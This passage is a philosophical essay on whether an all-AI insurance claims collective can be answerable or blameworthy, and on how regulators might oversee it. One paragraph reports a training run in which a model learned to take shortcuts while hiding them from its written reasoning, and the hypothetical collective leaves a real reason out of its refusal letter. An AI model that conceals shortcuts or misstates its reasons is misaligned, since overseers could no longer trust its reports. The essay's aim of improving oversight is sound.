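Step 1 follows a common view. According to Hubbs, to answer for an action is to offer reasons that are at least meant to justify it. *Answerability without reasons* argues instead that people are mainly concerned with practical standards when they treat one another as answerable for intentional actions, and that people are answerable because they can deliberate and carry out complex actions. On this view, the patient could criticise the collective for refusing a treatment that the policy covers, whatever its reasons were. Step 1 would then name the wrong capacity, but a revised argument could survive, since a collective might follow complicated standards without having regard for anyone.

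It is harder to say whether a collective that weighs some reasons well is answerable for ignoring others. Shoemaker thinks companies are answerable because they can weigh reasons, make decisions and act on them. Since he doubts that psychopaths are answerable, he must think that companies weigh reasons better than psychopaths do. He reports a possible explanation from Björnsson and Hess, which is that employees can bring moral reasons into a company's deliberations and so may give the company access to more of these reasons than any single employee has.

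The claims collective has no employees to do this, but it resembles the company if its own agents can raise the danger to a patient and thereby change the decision. If that danger can never count against a refusal, the collective resembles the psychopath, and it may be answerable for its medical judgments but not for ignoring the patient's suffering. Step 1 therefore holds only if the collective can weigh the kind of reason that the complaint is about.

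The problem with step 2 is the word "heed". Heeding blame might mean only changing course when others object, which a collective already does when it reopens a case after a sound objection. Step 3 would then be false of every collective that revises its decisions, and the argument would apply only to collectives that give their reasons and never reconsider. The argument avoids this only if accountability requires more than revision.

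Shoemaker distinguishes regret from remorse. To regret a decision is to judge it a poor one and change how one makes such decisions. He believes a company can do the equivalent, and that it may not matter if the company lacks the feeling. But he thinks nothing a company does is equivalent to remorse. It makes sense to treat the two emotions differently because a critic of a policy gets what she wants when the policy changes, whereas an angry victim wants the acknowledgment that remorse involves.

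He also discusses Michael McKenna's argument that only an agent able to resent others can be a fitting target of resentment, because no other agent could understand what the resentful person is demanding. This support for step 2 is much weaker if Björnsson and Hess are right that guilt can serve its moral function without feeling.

Step 3 is the easiest to defend, because one example is enough. Even Björnsson and Hess could accept it for a collective that nobody had equipped with an equivalent of guilt. Sepinwall goes further and applies her argument from guilt to companies that are moral agents. The more serious doubt is whether language models have reasons of their own. If they don't, a collective made up of them may not be answerable either.

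### Disapproval, resentment and sanction

Whether step 6 follows from step 4 depends on what blame is, which philosophers have found hard to define. Brink and Nelkin (2024) argue that definitions based on a negative judgment or emotion face counterexamples, because people can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them, and can blame someone without emotion. Shoemaker, for example, mentions an exhausted mother who dispassionately blames her son for repeating a wrong. People use "blame" for at least three responses, and an agent can be open to one but not the others.

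| Response | What it involves | What the target needs | Does it fit an agent that is answerable but not accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | Judging that the agent weighed its reasons badly | Judgment of its own | Yes |
| Resentment | Anger at the agent's lack of regard | Empathy, on Shoemaker's view | No |
| Sanction | Imposing a cost because of what the agent did | Depends on the purpose of the sanction | Sometimes |

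The aftermath of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows how these responses can occur separately. Shoemaker, who lived in New Orleans at the time, recalls that everyone was angry but struggled to find a proper target. People boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years earlier, so the boycotts hurt independent owners. Sanctions did reach BP, which pleaded guilty to several counts of manslaughter and lying. By 2019, its criminal and civil payments had exceeded 42 billion dollars. Critics could also disapprove of BP's safety decisions without working out where to direct their anger.

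Individuals can also feel resentment or indignation without imposing a sanction. Rudy-Hiller gives the example of someone who learns of a sadistic crime against a child and wants the criminal to suffer. This person may not intend to make him suffer, and may not even think that doing so would be right.

It is less obvious that disapproval is a kind of blame. Shoemaker rejects the theory that all blame is protest, because each can occur without the other. Sister Helen Prejean, who campaigns against the death penalty, can protest against an execution by holding a candlelight vigil outside the prison without blaming anyone. People also sometimes blame a loved one who acted out of weakness, even though he never doubted their moral standing and so gave them no such doubt to protest against. Shoemaker concludes that there are several types of blame, and that protesting against a company's bad judgment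 is one of them. He therefore considers companies blameworthy, but only in the sense that corresponds to answerability.

The vigil makes this conclusion harder to defend. The state that carries out an execution is also a group that makes decisions, and Prejean disapproves of its decision and wants a different policy. If her protest isn't blame, it is unclear why a similar protest against BP would be. Shoemaker answers that Prejean is drawing attention to the violation of a norm without trying to enforce it. On this test, the patient would be blaming the claims collective if she insisted that it correct its breach of the policy, but not if she only publicised what had happened.

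Knudsen defines blame so broadly that believing disapproval of an agent is warranted counts as blaming it. A group psychopath is therefore still open to some blame, though not to resentment.

Someone who uses "blame" only for resentment can accept steps 5 and 6, but someone who also uses it for disapproval has to reject both. They may still agree about everything the patient can appropriately feel or do. Knudsen invites readers to choose other words for the emotions.

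### If answerability is the only kind of responsibility

The disagreement with Smith is substantive. She rejects step 2 because, in her view, even resentment presupposes only that its target is answerable. On that view, an agent that breaks a moral norm cannot be answerable without being open to blame.

This applies only to agents that are unfit for blame in principle. A critic guilty of the same fault may lack the standing to blame someone, but the person criticized is no less answerable.

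For the claims collective, Smith's theory leaves two possibilities. If the refusal reflected the collective's own judgment that the drug's price mattered more than the danger to the patient, she may resent the collective for it, even if it feels nothing. But if resenting the collective makes no more sense than resenting a till, the refusal didn't reflect any judgment of the collective's own, and its letters aren't really answers. The theory doesn't determine which of these is true.

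People will probably reason from whichever claim they find more certain. Many will be sure that it is silly to resent five computer programs, and will infer that the programs have no reasons of their own. Reruns provide some evidence that the collective does have reasons of its own, since they can show what it treats as a reason without assuming anything about resentment. A pluralist can accept this evidence and still think resentment is misplaced.

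Smith could appeal to the ethics of blame to try to explain why resentment seems misplaced. How strongly the patient should react depends partly on her relationship with the collective, and they have only exchanged letters. This might explain why fury would be excessive, but not why even mild resentment seems to lack a suitable object.

### Asking for an answer without blaming

Several philosophers describe ways of holding people answerable without blaming them. Most discuss wrongdoers whom others could blame but have reason not to. Their accounts show that asking for an answer and blaming are separate activities, but they do not show that an agent can be answerable without being open to blame.

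Pickard (2014), in *Responsibility without Blame*, draws on her work in a therapeutic community for people with personality disorders. Patients who knew what they were doing were sometimes angry and threatening towards her for no reason. She could understand excusing them because of their disorder, or blaming them, but at first she couldn't see how her colleagues held them responsible without blaming them. She warns that without this approach, staff can fall into a "rescue-blame trap", where they either insist that the patient couldn't help it, which makes it senseless to ask for change, or blame the patient, which risks causing shame, distrust and even self-harm.

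Her solution is to separate responsibility, which depends on whether the patient had a choice and some control, from blame, which concerns how other people respond. Lacey and Pickard (2012), in *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room?*, apply this distinction to criminal punishment. Saying that someone is "to blame", they note, can mean that he is blameworthy, that others should blame him, or that they do blame him. In their account, patients can be blameworthy, and clinicians avoid only "affective blame", meaning hostile reactions such as anger, contempt and disapproval. Patients still have to explain themselves, and clinicians can, without resentment, sanction those who don't change by withdrawing privileges or temporarily suspending them from the group.

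Lacey and Pickard include disapproval among the hostile reactions, although Knudsen and Shoemaker consider it the fitting response to an answerable agent. Clinicians who follow Lacey and Pickard's model therefore hold back disapproval as well as resentment. The evidence that they need to was limited. Lacey and Pickard knew of research suggesting that compassion helps treatment, but knew of no independent research showing that blame harms it.

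A collective without feelings can't feel rejected or ashamed, so these reasons for sparing patients blame don't apply to it. Pickard also argues that a society that failed to protect children from severe hardship may lack the standing to blame the adults they become. By similar reasoning, the insurer's staff would have little standing to blame a collective they had designed, but the patient could still blame it.

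Andrea Westlund, in *Answerability Without Blame?*, defends a similar approach outside the clinic. She criticises what she calls strongly verdictive blaming, which passes judgment on the wrongdoer as a person and treats him as deserving hostility. Such blaming tends to end moral discussion with him. Asking him for an answer without such a judgment still treats him as a moral peer. This expects a lot of him, so her approach wouldn't suit a collective that can't take part in moral discussion.

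The legal philosopher Antony Duff separates answerability from liability in *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*. For example, a woman who hits a man may have to answer for it, but she isn't liable to punishment if she was defending herself. Unlike Shoemaker, Duff argues that answerability works similarly in morality and law. Whoever demands an answer must have the standing to ask and be ready to listen. The other person's capacities matter both when they act and when they are asked to answer.

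This last requirement could be a problem for AI collectives. If the insurer shuts down the five agents as soon as the letter goes out, nobody is left to answer the patient's complaint. A new collective with the same design could explain the refusal, but it would be answering for a decision that other agents made. Duff's distinction also doesn't establish step 6. An answerable agent can escape liability by giving a good answer, but it doesn't follow that an agent could give a bad answer and still be unfit for blame.

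Derk Pereboom holds that anyone can be answerable without deserving harm. He and Caruso deny that people ever deserve blame or punishment in the basic sense, that is, simply because they did wrong, and offer a forward-looking account instead. *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism* explains that Pereboom still allows people to blame someone by asking for her reasons, telling her that what she did was wrong, and asking her to try to get rid of the disposition behind it. The aims are to improve her moral character, protect others and bring about reconciliation. Pereboom counts this as blame, so on his account people who are answerable are still open to blame of this kind.

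On Pereboom's view, an AI collective, like a person, can't deserve harm in the basic sense. Asking it for reasons might still protect patients if it could change in response. Reconciliation is a less plausible aim, because the collective and the patient have little relationship to repair. *Accountability, Answerability, and Freedom* (2016) challenges the assumption that deserving blame requires more freedom than being open to moral criticism. Even if that challenge succeeds, it doesn't show that an answerable AI collective deserves blame, since the collective may lack feeling rather than freedom.

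Shoemaker and Sepinwall discuss agents that can't be fitting targets of blame, or at least of angry blame, because of what they are. Shoemaker concentrates on what he calls the pure case, in which a company makes a wrongful decision that no member endorsed or is blameworthy for. In ordinary cases, people can be angry with a chief executive, which makes it easy to miss that the company itself can't acknowledge what it did. Pickard's clinicians withhold anger for the patient's sake, whereas Shoemaker thinks anger at the company itself would be a mistake. If the claims collective refused a treatment that all three assessors favoured, that could be a pure case, though people at the insurer might still be to blame for designing the collective.

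### Demanding reasons or inspecting a mechanism

A more serious objection is that asking a collective for its reasons is only a form of inspection if the collective lacks moral competence. A doctor may ask a delirious patient what year it is in order to assess him, and an engineer may ask an AI system why it refused a request in order to find a fault. If the system can't recognise moral reasons, the objection goes, asking for its reasons can't be a moral demand. The questioner has adopted Strawson's objective attitude towards the system and is only pretending to reason with it.

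Knudsen's reply is that someone who holds a reactive attitude grants its target some say in how to use a capacity. This suggests a test for distinguishing a request for justification from an inspection. Someone who asks a system for a justification treats its response as a claim that might be right and might show her own judgment to be wrong, while someone who inspects the system treats the response only as evidence about it.

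Knudsen also denies that all reactive attitudes are attempts to communicate, since hurt feelings and guilt don't obviously have that purpose. This may explain how people can disdain a mob that can't reply, but it doesn't make the mob answerable, since he says answerability requires the capacity to communicate.

The claims collective can sometimes pass the test. If it writes in its letter that the cheaper drug works in most similar cases, the patient's doctor may look at the evidence and change the prescription. A laboratory machine can also change a doctor's mind, but it only supplies a measurement, while the collective takes a position on how much the evidence should count. A doctor who considers whether that position is right treats the collective as a participant, at least on the question of which drug to try.

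Knudsen's reply is less convincing when the complaint is moral. Someone who asks the paramilitary unit in his example to justify an order is speaking to soldiers who may understand the moral demand, even though it plays no part in the unit's procedure. Their presence may be why the demand feels like more than inspection.

An all-AI collective may have no members who understand the demand. Its agents may write fluently about the patient's suffering, but Knudsen allows that a group psychopath can cite apparent moral reasons without recognising their force. If her suffering can never count against a refusal, the objection is correct, because asking the collective why the suffering didn't count can at best produce an accurate report about the collective.

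Pickard's clinical model suggests a different test. Clinicians ask a patient to explain harmful behaviour so that the patient can learn to act differently, whereas an engineer usually asks for an explanation in order to repair the system. By this standard, the collective answers the patient who objected if her objection leads it to reconsider how it weighs price against danger. If it only produces a report that helps staff rewrite its instructions, the staff are inspecting the collective.

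In *The nurturing stance*, Brandenburg argues that Pickard's solution fails to explain clinical practice and proposes a further stance that philosophers have neglected. People who can nurture an agent's capacities may have an alternative to reasoning with it as an equal or managing it as an object. Parents ask a small child why she hit her brother even when she can't yet give much of an answer, partly to teach her to think about reasons. People could do something similar with a collective that learned from objections, but not with one that started every case with no memory of earlier ones.

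The inspection objection therefore makes the argument harder to apply. The collective must be able to count the patient's danger as a reason against refusing her, but lack whatever else accountability requires. If empathy only means seeing reasons in another person's point of view, that ability may be enough to make it accountable. But in the 2019 article, Shoemaker requires an accountable agent to be able to see and feel other people's interests as they do. A collective that recognised the danger but felt nothing could be answerable without being accountable in this sense. It would be a better example for the argument than a group psychopath that couldn't recognise moral reasons at all.

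### The verdicts on the refusal

Suppose the claims collective is of this kind. It refused the treatment because it gave the drug's price more weight than the danger to the patient, and it reopens cases when someone refutes its reasons, but none of its agents feels anything. The philosophers in the table wrote about people and companies, so these verdicts on the collective extend their views.

| View | Is the collective answerable? | Can the patient blame it? |
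|---|---|---|
| Knudsen | Yes, if it could cite the reasons that justified the refusal | She can disapprove of its judgment, but not resent it |
| Shoemaker | Yes, because it can weigh the danger against the price | She can protest against its judgment, but anger doesn't fit |
| Smith | Yes, if the refusal reflected its own evaluative judgment | Yes, and she can resent it |
| Pickard | Only if it had a choice and knew what it was doing | If so, it is blameworthy, but she can respond without hostility |
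| Westlund | Only if it can take part in moral dialogue | If so, she could, but may do better to ask for an answer without passing judgment on it |
| Pereboom | Yes, if it responds to reasons | She can criticise it and ask it to change, but it doesn't deserve harm |
| Duff | Yes, if it can still answer when she asks | Only if it lacks a good answer |

On all of these views, an answerable collective is open to criticism if it judged badly and has no good defence. The conclusion that it isn't open to blame is therefore plausible only if "blame" means resentment or deserved harm.

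If reruns showed that the collective could never count danger to a patient against a refusal, Knudsen could still disapprove of its judgment, and Smith could still hold it answerable as long as the refusal reflected what it treated as important. But Shoemaker would have good reason to deny that it was answerable for ignoring the danger. The patient could still ask the collective why it preferred the cheaper drug, but she would have to ask the insurer's staff why her safety didn't count.

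## What the three relations imply for oversight

Overseers check what the claims collective does and correct its mistakes. They might work for a regulator, an ombudsman or the insurer's own complaints department. Each relation gives them a different task. If they know what the refusal is attributable to, they know what to correct. If someone is answerable for it, they can ask for reasons and test them. Accountability concerns who should bear the costs, and only a party with something to lose can bear them. Shoemaker and Knudsen did not write their theories for regulators, so treating the relations as tasks goes beyond their published work.

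### Three inquiries into one refusal

Suppose an inspector from the regulator takes up the patient's complaint and looks for something to change. New assessors and new wording make little difference to the refusals, but a single copy of the model refuses far fewer patients than the collective does. He finds in the logs that the coordinator orders a second vote after most approvals but hardly ever after a refusal, which may explain the difference. He tells the insurer to change this, without having to decide whether the habit amounts to a value. He does need to know that the habit belongs to the collective, because a fault in one assessor would have affected only the files it voted on. This habit may have harmed many other patients, so he has their files reopened too.

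The inspector then asks why the collective refused this patient. The letter's stated reason is that a cheaper treatment would work. Reruns show that the drug's price also affected the decision, but the letter left this out. Correcting the coordinator won't give the patient an honest answer, so the inspector has the insurer tell her that the price played a part and has the collective decide again without considering it.

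Finally, somebody has to pay for the extra care she now needs. The collective owns nothing, so the inspector turns to the insurer. He can do this without deciding whether it is appropriate to blame the collective.

| Relation | Task | In the claims case | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Find what to correct | Change when the coordinator orders second votes | Replacing an assessor |
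| Answerability | Obtain reasons and test them | Rerun the file and tell the patient about the price | Accepting a well-written letter |
| Accountability | Place costs on someone who can bear them | Make the insurer pay for her care | Fining a budget that the insurer can refill |

The inquiries can interfere with one another. If the inspector can fine the insurer for whatever its collective admits, the insurer has a reason to build a collective that admits very little.

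### Answers and consequences

Political scientists use the word "accountability" more broadly than Shoemaker does. Andreas Schedler's essay *Conceptualizing Accountability* (1999) combines answerability, which means that officials have to inform others of what they do and explain it, with enforcement, which means that they face punishment for misconduct. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body entitled to ask for reasons and judge the answer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct and may face consequences. Both definitions combine having to explain one's conduct with being liable to consequences for it, which pluralists about responsibility keep apart.

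Bovens insists that openness alone is not enough for accountability. An insurer could publish every log its AI collective produces without owing any particular person a reply. He also holds that an actor who cannot face consequences is only volunteering information, though consequences don't have to follow every time.

An obvious objection is that such a collective can give reasons but can't suffer for bad ones. Schedler thought that exposing misconduct without consequences would usually look weak. A book chapter, *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability includes building and using the capacity to sanction misconduct. Without that capacity, the collective might keep refusing the patient for the rest of her life, even if it explained each refusal promptly and courteously.

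Somebody has to have a reason to care about the answer, as the objection says, but it doesn't follow that this has to be the collective. Bovens points out that ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions but can still be very effective at getting people redress. They report to a parliament, which presses a minister, who presses the agency. Bovens also counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence. An ombudsman who could overturn refusals would give the patient her treatment whether or not the collective minded. The collective could supply the reasons while the insurer faced the consequences. This division extends Bovens's account, which was about officials and public institutions, to a case where the party that answers has nothing to lose.

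Imposing consequences can also do harm. Gersen and Stephenson (2023), in *Over-Accountability*, describe situations in which holding an agent to account makes it less likely to act in the interests of those it serves. Even rational people will reward bad decisions if they know too little about them. A regulator can easily count unnecessary treatments, but the harm from refusals is harder to count because it is spread across hospitals and homes. If the regulator penalised insurers only for what it could count, it would encourage more refusals like the patient's. The evidence on sanctions is also less settled than their reputation suggests. GPSA's *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022) examined 11 meta-reviews and 35 cases to assess how much is known about whether and when sanctions improve public services.

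### Investigating without blame

Air accident investigators ask people for their reasons without trying to assign blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the only aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. A pilot's mistaken reasoning is valuable to investigators because whatever misled her may mislead someone else.

Several arrangements make aviation accident investigations work. Flight recorders give investigators evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the Department of Transportation, which regulates aviation, and can compel testimony. The law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The board cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those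 addressed to the department. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

Courts can still award damages, and the regulator can still suspend a licence, but they have to gather much of their own evidence. People can also be penalised for refusing to cooperate. According to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), the political scientist Staffan Lindberg includes a similar power in his definition of accountability, under which the forum may sanction an actor that fails to justify its decisions. A regulator could use sanctions in this way to penalise the insurer for missing logs or evasive letters, without adding a penalty when it reports an embarrassing reason.

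Shielding AI agents from blame may be useful even though they have no careers to protect, because training can teach a model to leave things out without giving it anything to fear. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which engineers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

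The result supports keeping reason-giving separate from penalties, at least in training. If the insurer retrained its assessors whenever their notes mentioned a drug's price, the notes might stop mentioning price while refusals still depended on it. But the result comes from one accidental run with one model, and it doesn't show what happens when developers find shortcuts by other means and penalise the shortcuts themselves. A penalty in training also changes the model directly, whereas a fine gives a company a reason to behave differently. The case for protecting what the insurer's staff tell an investigator therefore rests more on experience with people, such as pilots, than on Google's result.

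If regulators could not use an assessor's notes as evidence for fines, some companies would escape penalties they deserved. The notes might show, for example, that the assessor recommends refusal when patients seem too ill to appeal. A regulator that had read this would find it hard to fine the insurer only for what it could prove from other sources. This drawback is easier to accept when the same fault could affect thousands of files, because finding and fixing it early will usually protect more patients than punishing one refusal.

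### Who answers when the collective cannot

Sometimes the collective can't answer. The insurer may have shut down the agents, or the patient may ask why her safety didn't count when the collective had no way to consider it. The people behind the collective can't give its reasons either, since they never saw her file. It may then seem that nobody is answerable for the refusal.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, denies this. On his view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. He calls this strict answerability and illustrates it with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through sheer bad luck, runs over and kills a child. Because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents, the child's parents may ask the driver to explain what happened, assure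 them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. The driver would wrong them if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him.

Kiener bases this on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If someone fails to act on a reason, it still gives them a reason to do the next best thing. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver can't undo the accident, and the next best thing includes answering for it. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases rather than as a proof.

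Shoemaker says that the driver is not answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgment and he has no reason to drive differently in future. Part of this dispute may be about what counts as an answer. "I did my best, and it was beyond my control" gives the parents some assurance, but it isn't a reason for hitting the child. One could accept that the driver owes them this assurance but call it a duty to give an account, and keep "answerability" for decisions made for reasons. Strict answerability also differs from strict liability in law, where proof of care makes no difference, because Kiener's driver can escape blame by showing that he was careful.

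The insurer's staff seem to meet both of his conditions. They helped cause the refusal by setting up the collective and writing its rule, and an insurer is obliged to guard against refusing treatment that its policies cover. The staff can't tell the patient why the collective gave the price more weight than the danger, but they can tell her why they let it decide alone, what tests they ran first, and what they will do now. Their reasons for their own decisions may matter more to her than the collective's reasons.

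Kiener thinks the trouble with AI is that too many people are answerable rather than too few. For a crash involving a self-driving vehicle, he lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users among those who played a part. The patient might likewise get a partial answer from each of ten people, all of whom could truthfully say that others were involved. Cranefield and Oren mention in passing a tool that managers have for this problem, a chart that lists everyone who works on an activity but names only one person as accountable. The insurer could name one person who must answer for refusals and could collect the partial answers for the patient.

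That person would owe her the reasons because the refusal affected her. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that discussions of explainable AI concentrate too much on what the responsible people need to know, and that these people also owe reasons to those on the other side of the relationship, whom he calls responsibility patients. He assumes that only humans can be responsible, but his point does not depend on it. A technical log might satisfy an engineer and still give the patient nothing she could use to challenge the refusal. His point also implies that the regulator cannot be the only forum, because if the inspector learns the real reason and keeps it to himself, the insurer has not answered to the person it harmed.

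A collective that answers well may make all of this harder. *Unowned Reasons*, a thesis about public institutions, describes "answerability theater", in which people still sign decisions and follow procedures but nobody can defend the reasons. It argues that even a perfectly accurate rationale is deficient if no one has to defend it, revise it or withdraw it. Suppose a manager signs the collective's letters. When the patient telephones, he reads the letter aloud, and when she objects, he puts her objection to the collective and reads out its reply. He is only relaying the collective's answers, although his name is on the letter. The insurer could test for this by asking him to defend a sample of refusals without consulting the collective. If he can't, the insurer should stop sending refusals in his name until someone can defend them.

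### Records and dialogue

Cranefield and Oren consider how engineers could build agents that take part in accountability, both by giving accounts and by demanding them. In their invented example, a robot delivers supplies several hours late after an earthquake, and injured people get worse. The human operator asks the robot why it was late. It had given way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle not on its map. She asks why it didn't request a special mapping flight. It replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

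The operator lowers the limit to one hour and sends a delivery drone with the supplies. She also orders the mapping drones to fly more often, which postpones their maintenance. A few days later several of them stop working, and her supervisor finds that she hadn't consulted a technician. He introduces a rule that operators must consult one. Nobody blames the robot, but its answers lead to a better rule, and the human overseer also has to answer for her own decision.

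An agent can answer in this way only if it has kept the right records. Cranefield and Oren propose a "trace" of each task, containing the relevant facts at each decision, the options the agent considered, what it chose and why, and what happened afterwards. For the claims collective, this would include which pages loaded, how each assessor voted on each condition and why, and every second vote the coordinator ordered. It is easy to forget to record what happened afterwards, but unless somebody records that the patient got worse, the collective and its overseers have no reason to look at the file again.

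Sending the patient the whole trace would not be much of an answer, since few people could understand it. Cranefield and Oren think the agent should choose a summary that fits the question and refine it as the discussion goes on. The questioner should be able to ask both "why" and "what if" questions, such as whether the collective would have approved the treatment under a different rule. Only a rerun could confirm the collective's answer to a "what if" question.

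They also separate remedies from fault. A tribunal may find that a building contractor followed every safety rule and still recommend a new rule. Cranefield and Oren borrow a list of remedies from work on public services that includes correcting the error, compensating the victim, preventing a repetition and sanctioning those responsible. The patient could receive her treatment and some money, and the insurer could change the coordinator, before anyone had settled whether the collective deserved a sanction.

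Most of these proposals are still research problems. Nobody yet knows how an agent should decide which facts are relevant enough to record, and one patient's trace may contain information about others. Overseers also have to decide when an inquiry is worthwhile. Each inquiry tends to add another rule, and Cranefield and Oren warn that software agents acting as overseers could build up bureaucracy as universities do. If every wrongful refusal led to another compulsory check on all files, other patients would wait longer for approval.

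### What EU law requires

If the insurer operated in the European Union, some of this would be a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Companies that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of a decision that seriously affects her, including the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The company that uses the system owes her this explanation, so the Act treats the insurer as answerable and does not address the status of its collective.

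The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so it is doubtful whether patients can rely on it any sooner.

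The claims collective may also fall outside that list. The list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance, and AI that helps public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A private insurer's decision about a single claim doesn't clearly belong to either group.

The patient might get more help from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. A company that relies on a contract or consent to make such decisions must let the person ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. She can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company turned a customer away because of an automated credit score. The EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complicated formula would not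 be enough. It suggested that a company might instead explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is much the same information a rerun provides.

### Dividing the costs

The burden of the refusal may fall on several parties, and an overseer needs a way to divide it. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) offers a formula. Its starting example is a hundred fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of the men overfish. Each man expects ten others to overfish whatever he does, so they all overfish. An earlier definition measured a person's blame by how much he thought he could change the outcome and how much he would have to give up to do so. Under that definition, each fisherman has almost no blame, although the group is clearly to blame.

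Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what a group could have achieved by coordinating. For any alternative that the group could have brought about, its degree of blameworthiness is

(fall in the probability of the bad outcome) × (N − extra cost) / N

where N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The group's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative gives. A group that had no affordable way to coordinate scores close to zero.

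The Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory, divides the group's blameworthiness among its members. Each member's share is the amount that its arrival adds to the group's blameworthiness, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. This is the only method that satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to all of the group's blame, they do not depend on the members' names, and a member's share never falls when that member contributes more to the blame of every possible group.

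Suppose all three assessors wrongly judged that the patient could wait, a careful second reading would have corrected an assessor's vote at a cost of 1, and N is 10. One assessor alone could not have changed the majority, so its score is 0. Any two could have prevented the refusal at a cost of 2, which gives them a score of 1 × 8/10, or 0.8. Adding the third doesn't raise the score. The three are in the same position, so each gets a third of 0.8, or about 0.27.

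An engineer may be able to use these shares to decide which agents to improve, but the patient can't collect money from an assessor. To compensate the patient, the overseer should apply the formula to parties with assets. Suppose a software company supplied the agents, and the collective wrongly refuses 10 per cent of patients who can't safely wait. The insurer could have had people review the refusals, and the supplier could have trained the agents better. Either measure would have cost a quarter of N.

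| Who acts | Wrongful refusals fall to | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer alone | 2% | 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06 |
| Supplier alone | 6% | 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03 |
| Both | 1% | 0.09 × 0.50 = 0.045 |

Together the two companies score 0.06, because their best alternative was for the insurer to act alone. The insurer adds 0.06 if it joins first and 0.03 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.045. The supplier adds 0.03 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is 0.015. If they split a $100,000 bill in the same proportion, the insurer would pay $75,000 and the supplier $25,000.

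The patient need not wait for this calculation. Friedenberg and Halpern mention joint and several liability, a legal rule that lets a victim recover the full amount from any party at fault. She could collect 100,000 dollars from the insurer, which could then pursue the supplier for its share.

The result depends heavily on the costs. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven in which five members vote against a measure that everyone thinks should pass. Two of the five have the same beliefs about the other members, but changing her vote would cost the first 2,000 and the second 500. The committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 from either member's point of view, but the first member's share is 0.073 and the second's is 0.120. In the claims case, if the insurer convinced the overseer that reviews cost twice as much, its share of the bill would fall from 75 to 62.5 per cent. The formula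 can use anyone's beliefs and costs, so the overseer should use its own estimates rather than the insurer's.

### When no single agent could have prevented the harm

Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov use a stricter test in two papers from 2025. They count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. If the outcome happens and no agent meets this test, there is a responsibility gap. When the three claims assessors vote at the same time, none of them can guarantee an approval, so every wrongful refusal leaves a responsibility gap.

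Jiang and Naumov (2025) explain in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that having agents act in a fixed order can help. Each agent then knows what the earlier ones did. If the assessors in the split vote had voted in order, assessor 3 could have guaranteed approval by voting that the patient couldn't wait. It would therefore have been the only one responsible for the refusal, even though it favoured approving the treatment.

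Having decisions made in sequence doesn't always close the responsibility gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. The board decides first but can't grant clemency alone, and once it refuses, the governor can't grant it either. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible under the test.

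Insurers should consider this when they add a human reviewer to an AI collective. If a treatment needs approval from both the collective and the reviewer, the arrangement works like the clemency procedure, and the reviewer cannot get a treatment approved once the collective refuses it. If she can approve any treatment that the collective has refused, there is no gap, and she is responsible under the test for every wrongful refusal, however little time she has to read the files.

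Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) examines who is responsible for a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for a harm. If the clemency board had supported the prisoner, the governor could have saved him and would have been responsible for not doing so. The board is therefore responsible for the gap, and the paper calls this second-order responsibility. The paper proves that if each agent acts once in a fixed sequence, and some combination of their actions would have avoided the harm, then someone is responsible at an order no higher than the number of agents.

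The theorem guarantees that there is a responsible agent, but not that an overseer can hold that agent to account. In the version of the claims procedure that needs two approvals, the agent with second-order responsibility is the collective, which can't pay for anything. According to the paper on gaps and diffusion, the owners and manufacturers of artificial agents should probably, for now, take responsibility for what those agents do.

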